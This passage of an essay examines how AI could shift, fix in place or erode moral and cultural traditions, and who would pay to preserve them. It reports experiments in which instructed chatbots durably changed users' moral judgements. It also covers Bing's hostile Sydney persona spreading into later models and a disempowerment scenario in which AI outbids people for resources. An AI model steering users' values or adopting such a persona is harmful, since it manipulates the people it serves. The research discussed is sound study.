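Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned from moral rules, such as a ban on causing harm (deontology), and the other from whatever would produce the most well-being (utilitarianism). The researchers measured people's own leanings with 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them, the harm would bring about a greater good, so the two approaches disagree. In the other ten, it would not, so both reject it. If a person rejects a share A of the harmful acts when the approaches agree and a share B when they disagree, the standard formulas are:

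utilitarian leaning U = A − B

deontological leaning D = B ÷ (1 − U)

Someone who rejects nine out of ten acts when the approaches agree and five out of ten when they disagree scores 0.4 for U and about 0.83 for D.

In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed them with one of the two chatbots, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again. Immediately after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological leaning and 0.98 in utilitarian leaning, with each group leaning more toward its chatbot's position. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. A difference of 0.53 means that the average member of one group scored higher than about 70% of the other group.

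A second experiment with 274 Americans included a group that used no chatbot, and found similar immediate effects. The shift towards rules was associated with less willingness to vote for eleven proposed policies, including legal euthanasia and compulsory vaccination. Lyu and colleagues inferred this link statistically, so it is weaker evidence than the change in judgements.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of everyday acts, such as a manager promoting an unqualified relative, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to lower high ratings and raise low ones. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the ratings it had tried to lower averaged 7.5 before the conversation, 7.0 after it and 6.8 two weeks later. For the 26 people with ratings it had tried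 to raise, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings did not change significantly after conversations with a neutral chatbot, which participants found about as convincing as the persuasive one.

Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people repeat them, though Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this out as the explanation. They also say the effect strengthened over the two weeks, but the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant.

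Both teams retested people on the same cases, so participants may partly have remembered conclusions they had already reached. Both had also told their chatbots to push in a particular direction. Ordinary chatbots may do this less consistently, but people can consult them every day for years. Small changes could also matter more in a community than in an experiment. If 21 households in the fishing village still enforce the rule and a chatbot changes the minds of two of them, a selfish crew risks less by keeping its fish.

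### Could AI fix present morals in place?

Models learn norms from human text and repeat them to users, whose writing then helps to train later models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop could lead to lock-in, in which some beliefs become dominant and persist while alternatives fade.

In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI all estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person gathers evidence and also consults the AI, giving its confidence a weight of λ₂. The AI adds up what the people believe, giving each person's confidence a weight of λ₁. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. One unit of confidence that everybody holds therefore comes back to each person as

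(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, this product is 1.21, so after ten trips through the AI the original unit has grown to 6.7. Real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so the echo of early mistakes eventually outweighs it and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81, so each echo is weaker than the last and the group eventually finds the truth.

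Lock-in looks easy here because the AI adds up people's confidence as if those people were independent witnesses. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would be λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than themselves. The proof also assumes there is a right answer. People disagree about whether moral questions have one, but double counting could still make a community more certain than its reasons justify.

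Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano played people consulting an authority that summarised their own opinions. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. The copies had instructions about how much to trust the authority, and these may have helped produce the result. Critics have raised the same problem with other simulated societies.

Evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues examined a year of conversations from 167,062 people on a site that offered ChatGPT. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards each time a new version of a model was released. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed in the same direction, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers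 do not know what caused the drops. The messages are only a rough guide to belief, since someone who stops asking a chatbot about religion may still go to church.

Jansson describes a similar possibility in terms of path dependence, where early choices limit later ones. People more readily accept new ideas that fit what they already believe, just as they keep an old keyboard layout because they have learned to type on it. Language models could spread present-day norms around the world and help keep them in place. Jansson leaves the outcome open, because models can also combine ideas in new ways, and personalised models could divide people into many small groups.

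Fixing present norms in place would do little for the fishing village, because its rule is rare in the text that models learn from.

### How averaging affects small traditions

Small traditions may disappear because an AI gives everybody much the same advice. Suppose a large community with 95% of the population rates a practice 8 on a scale from 1 to 10, and a small community with the other 5% rates it 3. An AI recommends the overall average, 7.75, and each year everyone moves 5% of the remaining distance towards it. After twenty years, the large community's rating has fallen by 0.16 points and the small community's has risen by 3.05. The overall average is still 7.75, so a national survey that reported only the average would show no moral change.

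Lock-in and the loss of small traditions are therefore compatible, but they imply different outcomes for a small community that already has strong views. Those views may harden if a chatbot mostly agrees with its users, or fade if it gives everybody the same advice. The compression that Vicario and colleagues found looks more like fading, although the model's answers centred on Western opinion rather than a world average.

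Giving each country its own AI might not solve this in the long run. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Evolution of Culture*, Hendriks, Sturm and colleagues (2024) simulated societies with national and global AI. They found that less globalised AI can promote diversity at first but risks eliminating it later. The risk was greater when people and AI drew less on each other's beliefs.

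National AIs could erode small moral traditions if people learn mainly from sources that already resemble them. Suppose ten countries each have one majority tradition and four small ones. Each country's AI keeps its majority tradition distinct from the others at first, but it is also familiar enough for local minorities to listen to, and it gradually draws them towards the majority. Once the forty small traditions have gone, only ten remain, and contact between countries can merge those too. Some minorities might have ignored a global AI because it seemed foreign. An AI that learned from its users could pick up a minority's views and pass them on, whereas one that learned little from them would keep repeating the majority's.

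This is only one possible mechanism, and a national AI would not necessarily favour the majority. But a Danish AI could easily protect Danish customs from American influence while making Faroese customs harder to keep.

Testing AIs one at a time could miss such losses. *Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that measuring how well each AI agent matches its assigned culture cannot show whether a group of agents preserves the differences between cultures. If five cultures agree on 80 of 100 questions, five identical agents could each score at least 80% while the group reproduced none of the differences.

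### Communities that shut out the world

A community could also use AI deliberately to protect its beliefs. Protecting them takes a lot of work at present. Parents who want to shield their children from mainstream culture have to check books and websites, find suitable teachers and live near families who agree with them. Their children may also find it harder to get jobs outside the community.

AI could remove most of the drawbacks of isolating a religious community from outside ideas. It could write thousands of exciting novels that never contradict a church's teaching, and tutor children in advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution. It could read their messages and alert a parent or pastor at the first sign of doubt. If people no longer needed to work, a narrow education would disadvantage them less. And if medicine greatly extended human life, the elders who set the rules might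 never hand over power to a younger generation. In one scenario from discussions of advanced AI, a Christian group is still teaching its children in the year 3000 that the Earth is less than 10,000 years old.

The parents might have good reasons for caution, since the outside world could be full of AI-made media designed to capture attention and change people's values. Optimists expect that people who reflect enough will give up such isolation because they will want their beliefs to fit the evidence. But many people care more about a particular belief than about following arguments wherever they lead, and they might switch to an AI that agreed with them.

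Whether this counts as preservation or confinement depends largely on the children. An adult who joins a strict religious order knows roughly what life is like elsewhere, but a child whose every book and conversation has been filtered does not. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, arguing that the courts should also consider what the children wanted. Amish teenagers can at least see how their non-Amish neighbors live. If an AI filter hid that from them too, the right to leave would be much less useful to them.

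Shielding a community from every objection might also preserve less of its tradition than its elders hope. Christian moral thought developed partly through arguments with pagans, sceptics and other Christians. Without such arguments, a community may keep its conclusions but lose the ability to defend them or apply them to new questions. If an AI writes the stories, teaches the children and answers their doubts, the adults get less practice at all three, and the community comes to depend on a system that might serve a rival faith equally well.

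Partial protection can be reasonable, especially for a small group under pressure from a much larger one. For instance, a school can teach mainly in a minority language without hiding the majority's books.

### Asking a model from 1913

When people no longer hold a moral outlook, researchers can try to reconstruct it by training a model only on texts from the period. A current chatbot can imitate a Victorian, but its training data also covers how the century turned out and what later writers said about Victorians. In 2025 Hayk Grigorian, a student in Pennsylvania, trained a small model on texts published in London between 1800 and 1875. Later that year, researchers in Zurich and Cologne announced Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion weights. The earliest was trained on 80 billion tokens of text written before 1914, which predates both world wars.

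Such a model could help a historian see which arguments about empire or women's suffrage seemed respectable in 1913, and which assumptions writers did not bother to defend. Michael Varnum and colleagues suggested in 2024 that psychologists could survey historical models in place of people who are no longer alive. The developers of Ranke-4B say it will reproduce the racism, antisemitism and misogyny of its sources, which is part of its value to historians.

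But these models learn from what people published, and most people in 1913 published nothing. The fishermen's rule might not appear at all. It is also hard to infer what people did from what they wrote. Frequent sermons against drunkenness, for example, could mean that a town was sober or that it was full of drunks. And a model trained to continue old texts needs further training to hold a conversation. If developers use modern examples for this, the model may pick up modern manners and opinions.

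A period model could therefore help someone understand the arguments for an old norm, but it would be much less useful for finding out who obeyed it, who resented it and what happened to people who broke it.

### Should every moral tradition continue?

An old norm may do good for reasons nobody can state, which is one reason to keep it. Women in some Fijian villages traditionally avoid certain fish while pregnant or breastfeeding. Joseph Henrich and Natalie Henrich reported in 2010 that these taboos cover the most toxic species and reduce the risk of fish poisoning by about 30% during pregnancy and 60% during breastfeeding. Someone who judged the taboos only by the explanations people gave might have told the women to ignore them. Robin Hanson's idea of norm drift raises a more general worry that shared norms now change without enough selection to keep them adaptive.

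But the history of slavery shows how harmful continuity can be. Law, religion and economic interests supported slavery for centuries. Qiu and colleagues mention the acceptance of slavery as the kind of belief a society could lock in. If people in 1700 had relied on AI advisers trained on the writing of the time, those advisers would probably have defended slavery, and abolitionists would have had to argue against them too.

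People often revise a moral tradition by drawing on values it already has. Many abolitionists argued from the Bible, as did many of their opponents. Jansson cites research showing that both liberals and conservatives in the United States have become more accepting of gay marriage and less accepting of corporal punishment. Arguments about care and fairness persuade both groups, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuade mainly conservatives. When an AI gives everyone the same reasons, norms that rest on authority or purity may therefore be at a disadvantage, whether or not they are good.

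Ford and colleagues reject both discarding the past and preserving it unchanged. They compare a good relationship with the dead to tending a garden, which involves looking after old growth, pruning what is diseased and making room for new plants. They also warn that giving more authority to selected ideas of the dead usually serves some group among the living. The comparison doesn't settle who should do the pruning, but the people burdened by a norm surely need a say.

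Even a moral tradition that should end is worth recording. Historians need the sermons that defended slavery to understand how people came to accept it. An archive can keep those sermons, and a model trained on writing from that period can learn from them, without a chatbot repeating them as advice.

Customs that help some members of a family and burden others are harder to judge. Suppose a family expects its eldest daughter to give up her job and care for her parents, and she asks a chatbot what to do. It could tell her to put her career first, as the models in Jeripity Venkata's study probably would, or to obey. It might help her and the tradition more by explaining why families like hers have kept the custom, what other daughters have done, and who else could share the work.

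## Who has a reason to pay for preservation while people are still the customers?

Someone nearly always has to give something up to keep a tradition, and often it isn't the people who benefit. A daughter who leaves her job to look after her parents gives up her wages to keep her family's custom. The fishing crews give up fish to keep theirs, and an archive would spend about $60 of an archivist's time making the fisherman's notebook usable. While AI companies still earn their money from people, the burden of preservation could fall on the companies, on readers and listeners, on the communities that hold a tradition, or on taxpayers.

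### Why free copying may leave nobody better off

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers described a problem with copying that is now called Rogers' paradox. Suppose the world keeps changing, and each person can either find out what works now, which takes effort, or copy somebody else without that effort. While copiers are rare they do well, because most of the people they copy have up-to-date knowledge, so copying spreads. But copiers then increasingly copy other copiers, and more of what they learn is out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers do no better than people who find things out themselves, and at that point the average person is no better off than if nobody had ever copied. Some people must still be finding things out, because otherwise everyone's knowledge would soon be out of date.

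Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, simulated 1,000 people whose best course of action had a 1% chance of changing at each step. When everyone learned alone, the population's average success settled at 0.58. It was still 0.58 when the researchers added an AI that learned from the whole population at once and that anyone could consult for free.

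Le, whose experiments with lineages of models showed how rare words disappear, also modelled who would keep writing the fresh text. In this model, knowing a fact is worth 1. A person can find it out, which uses up c of that value and leaves 1 − c, or ask the latest AI for free and get the right answer with probability a. People switch to whichever option leaves them better off on average, so finding out and asking can coexist only when a = 1 − c. If c is 0.3, the AI's accuracy settles at 70% and everyone averages 0.7, the same as before the AI existed.

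To stay at 70%, the model needs some fresh text. Let f be the share of its training text that comes from people who found things out, and u the share of facts that change before the next model replaces it. If copying is perfect:

a = (1 − u) × [f + (1 − f) × a]

The bracket adds up what was right when people or models wrote it, and the first factor removes whatever has changed since. With u at 5% and a at 0.7, the bracket has to equal about 0.74, so f must be about 12%. If models write 30% of the text, people write the other 70%, and about 18% of people must keep finding things out. If models write 60%, that share rises to 31%.

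A figure of 30% is plausible. According to The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026), a Pew Research Center study released in August 2026 found signs of AI writing in over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT came out. But developers filter web pages before training on them, so the share in their training text may be quite different.

The cost of finding out matters more than one might expect. These are the results for other costs, with 5% of facts changing and models writing 30% of the text:

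| Cost of finding out | Model's accuracy | Fresh text needed | People who must find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 47% | 68% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 12% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 5% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 1% | 2% |

People put up with a less accurate model when its answers are hard to check. Anyone can look up a football score, so a model that often got scores wrong would lose its users. Checking the words of a dialect song might take a trip to a county archive, so people might keep asking a model that was right one time in five. On this reasoning, models would be least reliable about the knowledge that takes the most effort to preserve.

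A song doesn't go out of date the way a sports score or an address does, but Le shows that people have to keep paying even when nothing changes, because copying is imperfect. If each copy has a 90% chance of keeping an item and finding out costs 0.3, about 19% of the text must be fresh.

In reality some people find things out more easily than others. Le tried effort levels spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, again with models writing 30% of the text. The model's accuracy then settled at 81% and the average payoff at 0.84 instead of 0.70, so the strict paradox disappears. The gains went to the people who would have found it hardest to find things out. About a third of people found things out themselves and gained nothing, although everyone else's answers depended on them, which seems a good argument for paying them.

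#### When people can check an answer

Checking an answer often takes much less effort than finding it from scratch. Suppose a check costs 0.05, and people who discover a mistake then find out the truth at a cost of 0.3. Checkers write down only correct answers, so the next model improves. As it improves, checking becomes less worthwhile, and some people go back to simply asking. Checking and simply asking have equal payoffs when the model is right 93% of the time, and the average payoff is then 0.93 instead of 0.70. Checking brings this improvement only if it costs less than c × (1 − c), where c is the cost of finding the truth. That limit is 0.21 here. Above it, people stop checking and the model falls back to being right 70% of the time.

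So if the archive has put a scan of the notebook online, a link to it in a chatbot's answer could help the reader and also make later models more accurate.

Reliance on AI could also have the opposite effect. Collins and colleagues considered whether people who rely on AI get worse at learning for themselves. If that raised the cost of finding out in Le's model from 0.3 to 0.4 for everyone, the AI's accuracy and the average payoff would both settle at 0.6, and people would be worse off than before they had the AI.

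Le tested these results only against simulations built on the same assumptions, not with trained models or real users. The model also assumes that people want the facts in question. Nobody in it pays to find out something that no one is asking about, and in most years no one asks about the notebook.

### Why individuals may gain while their group loses

Practising a skill takes effort too, and people may stop if AI gives them a better result today. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) studies this by adding AI to Henrich's model of skills, in which learners copy the best practitioner and usually fall short. Learners can use AI as a complement, asking it for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, or as a substitute, letting it do most of the work. The researchers assume that both uses bring learners closer to the practitioner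 they copy but also make their results more alike, and that both effects are stronger with substitution.

In one of their comparisons, complementary use reduces the typical shortfall by 20% and the spread of results by 5%, while substitution halves both. The table applies those figures to the earlier example, in which a skill has 1,000 learners, a shortfall of 7 and a spread of 1.

| Use of AI | How far the average learner falls short of the teacher | Change in average skill per generation |
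|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | +0.5 |
| Complement | 5.1 | +1.5 |
| Substitute | 3.2 | +0.2 |

Among learners with the same teacher, those who use AI as a substitute do best, so anyone comparing results has reason to do the same. But once everyone does, hardly anyone surpasses the teacher, and the next generation has no better example to copy. In Zhong and colleagues' simulation, the population that used AI as a complement started behind the one that used it as a substitute, but overtook it after 18 generations.

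In the same model, substitution slows the decline of a skill that is already dying out. With a shortfall of 9, the skill declines by 1.5 per generation without AI and by only about 0.8 with substitution. A craft with too few practitioners might therefore last longer if machines did most of the work. However, the model counts whatever people produce with AI as their own skill, so we can't tell from it whether anyone could still do the work unaided.

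Selection between groups can reverse the result. Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups, one with no AI users, one with a few who used AI as a complement and one with a few who used it as a substitute. People copied the AI habits of others who did better. When anyone could copy anyone, substitution took over. When 85% of encounters were within a group, substitution spread too slowly to reach the complement group before that group's best performers had pulled ahead, and people in the other groups then copied them. With other settings, this happened only when more than about 90% of encounters were within a group.

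Few online groups of writers or musicians are that closed. A fiddle school whose pupils learn mostly from one another might be, and it could ask beginners to work out tunes without AI. But those pupils would sound worse at this year's concert than children who let software arrange their music.

All this rests on Henrich's model, which is disputed, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their own model has little direct empirical support. They also mention that people using AI might get through many more rounds of improvement in the same time, which could make up for the lost variety.

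### Do developers need human culture?

AI developers may seem to have a reason to pay for preservation, because they need human writing to train good models and avoid model collapse. There are signs that this writing is getting scarce. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast that developers would be training on roughly all public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Silicon Canals gives the June 2024 estimate of that stock as about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

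Developers may not pay people to write more even if text becomes scarce. Epoch AI, the research group behind the forecast, raised its estimate of the usable stock partly because developers can train on the same text several times. Fortune (2024) reports that the group thinks paying millions of people to write is unlikely to be an economical way to improve models. By a rough calculation, a trillion tokens is about 750 billion words, which would cost $75 billion at ten cents a word. The largest models train on many trillions of tokens.

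#### Old books

Buying what people have already written is much cheaper. ISBNdb offers AI developers printed books in lots of 1,000 to a million, from before 2022 because those contain no AI-generated text, according to 404 Media reporting cited in *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026). One second-hand bookseller in New York State used to get about three online orders a day and now gets dozens, many for obscure titles, according to *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (Inquisitr, 2026). The buyers often don't identify themselves, so the booksellers can only suspect that AI companies are behind the orders. In *The AI Book Devourer Is Feasting on New York's Bookstores* (Edwards, 2026), a New York bookseller calls the sales "a windfall" that saved two assistants' jobs.

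Shops that kept unfashionable books for decades now have buyers for them, but these buyers want only the text, and only once. In *Amazon destroying rare books to train AI (This week in books)*, Bransford (2026) summarises how 404 Media and a bookseller hid a tracking tag in a rare book and followed it to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where workers destroy books to scan them. Booksellers worry that some of the books are irreplaceable, according to Bilanz's *Alte Bücher werden in kleine Stücke zerlegt und für KI-Training genutzt* (2026) ("Old books are cut into small pieces and used for AI training").

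Competition makes this worse, because four companies could each cut up one of the five surviving copies of a local history, even though one scan in a public library would serve readers better. The broker supplies the companies under secrecy agreements, according to *Millions of books face destruction as AI companies race for training data* (Udinmwen, 2026), so they have little opportunity to coordinate.

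#### What is useful for training

The text that improves a model may not be the text people most want to keep. In Norway in 2024, Javier de la Rosa and colleagues trained models with and without various copyrighted works. Books and newspapers generally improved the models' scores on Norwegian tests, but fiction may have lowered them. The researchers hoped their results would help design a scheme to pay authors, but a scheme that paid strictly by those scores might give novelists nothing.

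Developers do sometimes invest in small traditions. In 2025 Meta released speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages and paid native speakers of some of them for recordings. Paying for recordings creates a useful record of a language but doesn't give the speakers' children a reason to learn it.

#### Licensing deals

Some developers also pay publishers. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) describes a list of such deals kept by Rob Kelly, a former licensing executive. In the best known, OpenAI pays News Corp $250 million over five years. At $60 a notebook, one year's payment would cover checking and cataloguing more than 800,000 notebooks like the fisherman's. But News Corp doesn't have to spend the money on such work, and Kelly thinks most of it is profit.

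Some publishers are still signing deals with AI developers. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* that Anthropic reached an agreement with the Associated Press, and Davies (2026) reports a deal lasting several years in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. Other publishers are suing, and Tobitt (2026) lists a case by Canadian publishers against Anthropic in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*. How much developers pay will therefore depend partly on judges. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a claim over pirated copies. Only books with a registered US copyright qualified, which excluded anything like a family's notebook.

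The deals increasingly pay for current material. Nearly all deals announced in 2024 covered training, but Kelly says training is now the emphasis in only 40 to 50% of deals. More of the money goes to publishers whose articles chatbots consult to answer questions. Deck (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* that Yahoo is the first customer for a collective licence that pays publishers according to how much of their content appears in answers and whether the answers credit them.

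Payment by use is fair in one way, but rarely used works earn almost nothing from it. If a fund paid $10 million a year for 100 million uses, the fisherman's songs, asked about once in 50 years, would earn ten cents in that time. Large publishers also have lawyers to negotiate for them, whereas Kelly finds that small ones mostly want chatbots to mention them.

#### Can developers make their own text?

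Developers may come to need less new human writing. Many now have a model rewrite web pages, for instance as tutorials or lists of questions and answers, and train on both versions. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found that the best share of rewritten text for general web data rose from under 10% in small training runs to 32% in the largest. For mathematics and code it reached 100%, probably because the rewriting model had itself learned from better examples than the web pages contained.

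These results are mildly encouraging for human writing. Two-thirds of the best mixture for general text was original, and every rewrite started from an original document. But Roberts and colleagues found that models trained on rewrites of a fixed collection did better than models trained on the collection alone, so a developer can get more out of the text it already owns instead of buying more. *RePro* (2025) describes training a model to rephrase web pages faithfully, in response to the shortage of good human text.

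Rewriting also suits some texts better than others. Rewriting "Hildina" as a list of questions and answers would keep the earl and the burning but lose all of the Norn.

A study reported in *The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, 2026) suggests that tiny amounts of human text could be enough to prevent collapse. Even if that is right for a model's general performance, preserving rare material seems to take far more, since Le's lineage with 10% human text still lost about half of its rare words. The developer has a strong reason to prevent collapse but only a weak one to preserve rare material, because few customers will notice that a rare word is gone.

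### Do audiences pay more for human-made work?

People usually say they value human work more. In 2023, Blaine Horton and colleagues published six experiments with almost 3,000 participants. People rated a picture lower when its label credited AI, even if they could see no difference between it and human work. Human pictures also seemed more creative when people saw them alongside AI-labelled ones.

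People who say they prefer human work may not act on that preference when they have to give up money or time. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson gave about 650 people the first half of a short story by ChatGPT, but told half of them that a human had written it. Readers who knew ChatGPT had written the story thought it less authentic, but they were willing to give up as much money and time to read the ending as the others were. Afterwards, nearly 40% of participants said they would have paid less for an AI story. A short story is a small purchase, and people might behave differently over a concert ticket or a painting.

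Publishers' sales rose 6.4% in the first nine months of 2026, according to a report cited in Bransford's *Book sales are booming (This week in books)* (2026). That suggests AI has not destroyed the market for books, but it doesn't show that anyone paid more for a book because a person wrote it. Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam reported in 2025 that after an online image marketplace began accepting AI images, they crowded out human-made ones.

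Any premium also depends on buyers knowing what they are buying. In a 2025 survey for the streaming service Deezer, 97% of 9,000 people failed a test that asked them to tell AI-made music from human recordings, and 80% wanted AI-made music to be labeled. If half of the "handmade" songs on a site were machine-made, a careful buyer would pay only about half of the premium, and honest musicians would lose money because other sellers had mislabeled their songs.

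If customers pay more for human work, the extra money would go to living people who can prove they made something. It could help a fiddler earn a living from old tunes, and so keep people playing them, which an archive can't do. But audiences pay for what they enjoy, so a singer who wants to fill a hall has reason to choose the three ballads everybody likes and leave out the other thirty.

### Rules and public money

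Governments can pay for things that few people want this year. One of the oldest ways they preserve such things is legal deposit, which requires publishers to give copies of what they publish to designated libraries. King Francis I introduced it in France in 1537. In Britain, publishers must send the British Library a copy of every printed book at their own expense, and five other libraries can ask for one. The rule covers a pamphlet that sold thirty copies as well as a bestseller, so nobody has to predict which books will matter.

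However, legal deposit can put the cost on the wrong people, including publishers who are already preserving old books. In 2018 the US Copyright Office demanded free copies of hundreds of titles from Valancourt Books, a tiny Virginia press that reprints forgotten novels, and threatened it with fines. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that this was an unconstitutional taking of property. Legal deposit also covers only published work, so it would never have covered the notebook. And it relied on books being expensive to produce. If AI makes it possible to publish millions of titles a year, libraries may again have to choose which ones to keep.

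Copyright exceptions remove an obstacle but don't provide money. Since 2019, European Union law has required member states to let libraries, archives and museums copy anything in their permanent collections to preserve it, even if a contract forbids this. American libraries can make up to three replacement copies of a published work that is damaged, lost or in an obsolete format, if they can't buy a new one at a fair price. These rules help institutions that already own a copy and have staff to work on it.

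The same European law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for analysis, which may include training AI, unless the owner objects. But they may keep the copies only as long as the analysis requires. This protects authors, but it also prevents a developer relying on this exception from turning its collection into a permanent archive.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, works mostly by persuasion. In 2021 its member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which encourages them to use AI to preserve heritage, including endangered and Indigenous languages. In 2025 an expert group convened by UNESCO published a report on AI and culture before a meeting of culture ministers in Barcelona. Neither document obliges governments to spend money, but ministries and campaigners can cite both when they ask for it. The documents also give governments that want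 recognition abroad a reason to start programmes, though perhaps not to keep paying for them after the launch.

### A community that kept control of its recordings

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, is an example of a community paying for preservation itself. It had decades of recordings of older speakers and wanted software to transcribe them. Building that software required examples of Māori speech matched to text, so in 2018 Te Hiku asked the public to read phrases aloud. In ten days, about 2,500 people contributed some 310 hours of speech, which Te Hiku used to build a speech recogniser for Māori.

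People gave their time because they wanted the language to continue and trusted the organisation asking. Te Hiku has turned down companies that wanted the data. It shares the data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which requires projects to benefit Māori people. A commercial buyer would have paid for the recordings and decided alone what to make from them. Te Hiku's licence favours tools that help people learn and use the language, so the recordings help keep it alive as well as document it.

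A community's control over its recordings has limits. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on more than a thousand hours of Māori audio without any agreement with Te Hiku. A licence can protect only what a community has not already put online, and keeping recordings offline makes them harder for its own members to find. A strict guardian might also turn away an outsider like George Low, who wrote down "Hildina" when no one in the community had.

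The broadcaster needed money as well as volunteers. In 2019 the New Zealand government awarded the broadcaster's language technology project NZ$13 million over seven years. A people with fewer speakers, no radio station and an unsympathetic government would find it hard to do the same.

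## What would AI systems keep if they no longer depended on people?

Te Hiku Media could turn technology companies away because it had recordings they wanted, and it could ask its government for money because Māori people vote and pay taxes. That leverage lasts only while companies and governments need something from people. If AI systems came to do most of the work, direct most of the money, and make and consume most of the culture, a song that only people wanted might earn nothing for whoever preserves it.

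Nobody knows whether AI systems will ever stop depending on people, and the present economy is a long way from that point. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and that about 60% of GDP pays for labour. It describes how this could change without any AI plotting against people. Companies and governments hand one task after another to machines that do it better or more cheaply, and those that refuse lose ground to the rest.

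### Culture that people no longer have to carry

Their argument about culture has five steps:

1. Until now, ideas, customs and songs could last only if people took them up and passed them on.
2. Customs that helped a community tended to spread as the community did well, and customs that ruined a community tended to disappear with it.
3. Culture has therefore stayed tolerably good for people, although nothing in the process aims at human welfare.
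4. AI can make, choose, spread and consume culture, so culture may no longer need people.
5. Culture may then change to suit whatever AI systems find easy to understand, pass on or use, whether or not people benefit.

Printing presses and video cameras also changed culture enormously, but people still had to write the books and watch the films. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to hand over more of these roles to AI for ordinary reasons, such as an AI companion's endless patience or an AI songwriter's ability to suit one listener's taste cheaply. Once most people's friends use such systems, avoiding them means missing out.

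They describe Sydney as an early sign of the fifth step. Sydney was a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the character became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce a similar character in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company. But this is weak evidence that machines can sustain a culture alone, because much of Sydney's spread was due to people who found it fascinating.

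Whether a piece of culture spreads or declines can depend on how much people and machines each pass it on. For example, an ideology that ruins its followers might shrink by 5% a year when people pass it on and grow by 3% when machines do. It would then shrink by 1% a year if machines did half of the passing on, and grow by 1% if they did three-quarters. A ballad that people love could decline for the same reason. If it gains 1% a year through people and loses 3% through machines, it declines once machines do more than a quarter of the passing on. This assumes that everyone draws on the same pool of songs, so a village whose singers learned only from one another could still keep the ballad.

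Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, human culture flourishes and its traditions are still practiced, but it does little to shape the dominant culture. The researchers compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In the more severe outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, culture changes too fast for anyone to follow, and ideologies that harm people can survive without human believers.

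The second step is probably the weakest. Competition between societies works slowly, and slavery lasted for centuries while it enriched the people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the protection was far from perfect, but their argument needs only some protection, and it seems right that people keep singing a song only if it pleases or serves somebody. None of this directly threatens stored records, because a recording can survive on a working disk even if nobody sings the song.

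### Would people notice the loss?

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) extends the argument and calls cultural loss "self-concealing". People notice when they lose their jobs, but culture shapes what people want, so those who grow up in a changed culture may not miss what was lost. Sahoo is most concerned about AI companions, therapists and debating partners, because people form and test their values largely by talking to one another.

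This is plausible for later generations but less so for those living through a change. Thomas Irvine regretted that his grandfather's Norn ballads had died with him, and Faroese scholars saw the end of Norn as a warning. Their grandchildren might have felt no loss if nobody had written anything down. Old records are therefore useful even if nobody likes them, because they let people compare their own tastes with earlier ones.

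Sahoo proposes that governments track human influence over culture with an index, and that citizens' assemblies set limits for AI systems. One part of the index divides the diversity of AI output by the diversity of human culture, with a maximum of 1. If human culture scores 3 and AI output scores 1.5, the result is 0.5. If the human score then falls to 1.5 and the AI score stays the same, the result rises to 1, although everyone has less to choose from. Sahoo recognises the problem and says that assemblies would need to reset the required minimum. Comparing both scores with a fixed historical baseline would be safer.

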